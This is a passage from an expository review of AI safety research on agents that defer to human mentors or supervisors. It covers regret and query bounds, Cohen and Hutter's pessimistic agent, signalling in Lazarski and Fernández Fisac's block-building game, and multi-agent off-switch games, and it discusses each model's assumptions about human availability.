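The positive result requires the agent to know a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. The algorithm maintains a weight for each candidate policy, asks in a random fraction of rounds, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It also asks when its proposed action is one that the mentor has never chosen in a sufficiently similar situation. Up to constant factors, the bounds are:

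- expected regret: (*d*L/σ) · T^(−1/(2*n*+1)) · log T
- expected number of questions: T^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)) · ((*d*/σ) log T + Dⁿ)

Here *d* measures the complexity of the class of policies, σ is larger when situations are more evenly spread out, and D is the greatest distance between any two situations. Both the regret and the share of rounds with a question go to zero as T grows, but possibly very slowly. The next table gives the powers of T for a million rounds, leaving out the other factors.

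| Dimensions (*n*) | Share of rounds with a question | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |

These are upper bounds, so the algorithm may ask far fewer questions in practice. But with ten dimensions, the term for questions takes 10⁴² rounds to fall to 10%, so the guarantee is most useful for simple tasks.

The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, since the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor for some task is almost always safe, it may be better not to automate it. But they assume that the mentor answers every question and follows a fixed policy. If 1% of 100,000 questions went unanswered, the agent would act in 1,000 rounds without the answer it asked for. Many of those rounds would involve unfamiliar situations, where the proof no longer bounds the harm.

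### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also give their agent a mentor, but the agent decides when to ask based on how badly things could go. It assigns a probability to each model in a large set of world models and revises these probabilities as it learns. It takes the most probable models until they account for a share ρ (β in the paper) of the total probability. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

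The agent decides whether to hand over to the mentor by randomly drawing one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their probabilities. It hands over if the mentor's expected reward under these models exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if heads earns 1 and tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses between them at random, the agent learns to favour heads.

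Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. Suppose Alice's assistant has never emptied a client's archive. One of its models matches the real world exactly, except that all rewards stop forever once somebody empties an archive. No evidence can count against this model until that happens. If the assistant is pessimistic enough to keep the model in its set, the worst-case value of emptying an archive is zero, so it will do something else or let the mentor decide. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause such an event is at least

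1 − (1 − ρ)/*w*

where *w* is the probability that the agent initially gave to the model in which the event is disastrous. If *w* is 1 in 100,000, a 99% guarantee requires ρ to be 99.99999%. A period in which the mentor makes all the decisions can reduce the pessimism required, because it raises the probability of accurate models before the agent takes over.

Neither the designer nor the mentor has to know which events to fear. The mentor only has to act safely, which is much easier for an inattentive or easily misled human than recognising danger in the assistant's plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that someone may fail to recognise a complicated plan as dangerous even though they would never carry it out by accident themselves.

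The human's availability matters more. The mentor in this model chooses an action every time the agent asks, and the model doesn't specify what happens if the mentor doesn't answer. The agent always asks when every plan could be worth nothing in the worst case, so an absent mentor would leave it with no acceptable option. There is no known limit on how many questions the agent may ask in a finite period, and computing its choices is infeasible except with very simple sets of models. Its caution applies to good events as well as bad ones, so it would probably leave any new kind of success to the mentor.

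### Learning more from one action

An assistant could also need less of a person's time by learning more from each of their actions. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, the person wants one of two shapes. Starting at the side works for both, but starting on top works only for the second. A person who is trying to be understood will therefore start on top whenever they want the second shape, so a robot that expects such hints can infer from a block at the side that the person wants the first.

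Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in games they call *action-separable*. Every goal in such a game must have its own signal, and sending the signal must not reduce the payoff. The paperclip example is not action-separable, because making one of each item reduced the human's payoff by 0.02. Solving an assistance game is usually intractable, but their algorithm checks whether a game qualifies and finds the solution in time proportional to the number of goals and the number of pairs of human and robot moves.

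The method relies heavily on the human's accuracy. Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief that the human wants the first of two shapes. The human does want it, and signals this by placing a block at the side. At one noise level in the model, people send the wrong signal 29% of the time when they want the first shape and 39% of the time when they want the second. The robot's belief then rises only to 31%, so it builds the wrong shape. With a fifth of that noise, the error rates fall to 1% and 10%, and the robot's belief rises to 71%.

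The human must also mean to teach. If people want the first shape 20% of the time and never misplace a block, the robots succeed this often:

| | Human chooses moves as signals | Human chooses moves as if working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot interprets moves literally | 80% | 80% |
| Robot interprets moves as signals | 100% | 60% |

The literal robot builds the second shape every time, while the other robot misunderstands people who want the second shape and happen to start at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this concern, but reply that the second robot is still more responsive because the human can get either shape by learning which move produces it. That is a good reason for a frequent user to prefer it, but a weaker one for a first-time user.

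A design that needs one human action instead of several would help a person who has little time. But the human in this game moves in every round, so the model doesn't cover someone who does nothing.

### Several agents that can call a supervisor

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) extends the off-switch game to two agents. Each agent can choose between two actions or let a human choose for it. The human picks the better action with probability *p* and the worse one otherwise.

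In one version, an agent defends a computer network against an attacker, and the human sees the attacker's move before advising the defender. If *p* is above the usual threshold for a binding answer, max(G, L)/(G + L), the defender gains by asking the human. Here G is the expected advantage of the first action in cases where it is better, and L is the expected advantage of the second action in cases where that one is better. Both are averages over the attacker's possible moves as well as the defender's uncertainty.

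When two robots serve the same human, a robot can become less likely to call the human as the human becomes more accurate. Dable-Heath and colleagues find this effect in robots that aren't sure which of two games they are playing, for some beliefs about the game. In one game, each robot has a best action whatever the other does. In the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, each robot's best action depends on the other's choice. A designer who knew only how each robot behaved alone could easily miss the effect.

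Dable-Heath and colleagues expect agents with more possible actions, or more opponents, to ask less, because they then learn less from an unreliable human. They also point out that an agent that asks every time is no longer autonomous, and leave open how to limit its requests to critical decisions. In their model, the human answers every request immediately, even when both agents ask at the same time. The stalled cars in San Francisco showed that this assumption can fail badly when many machines call the same people.
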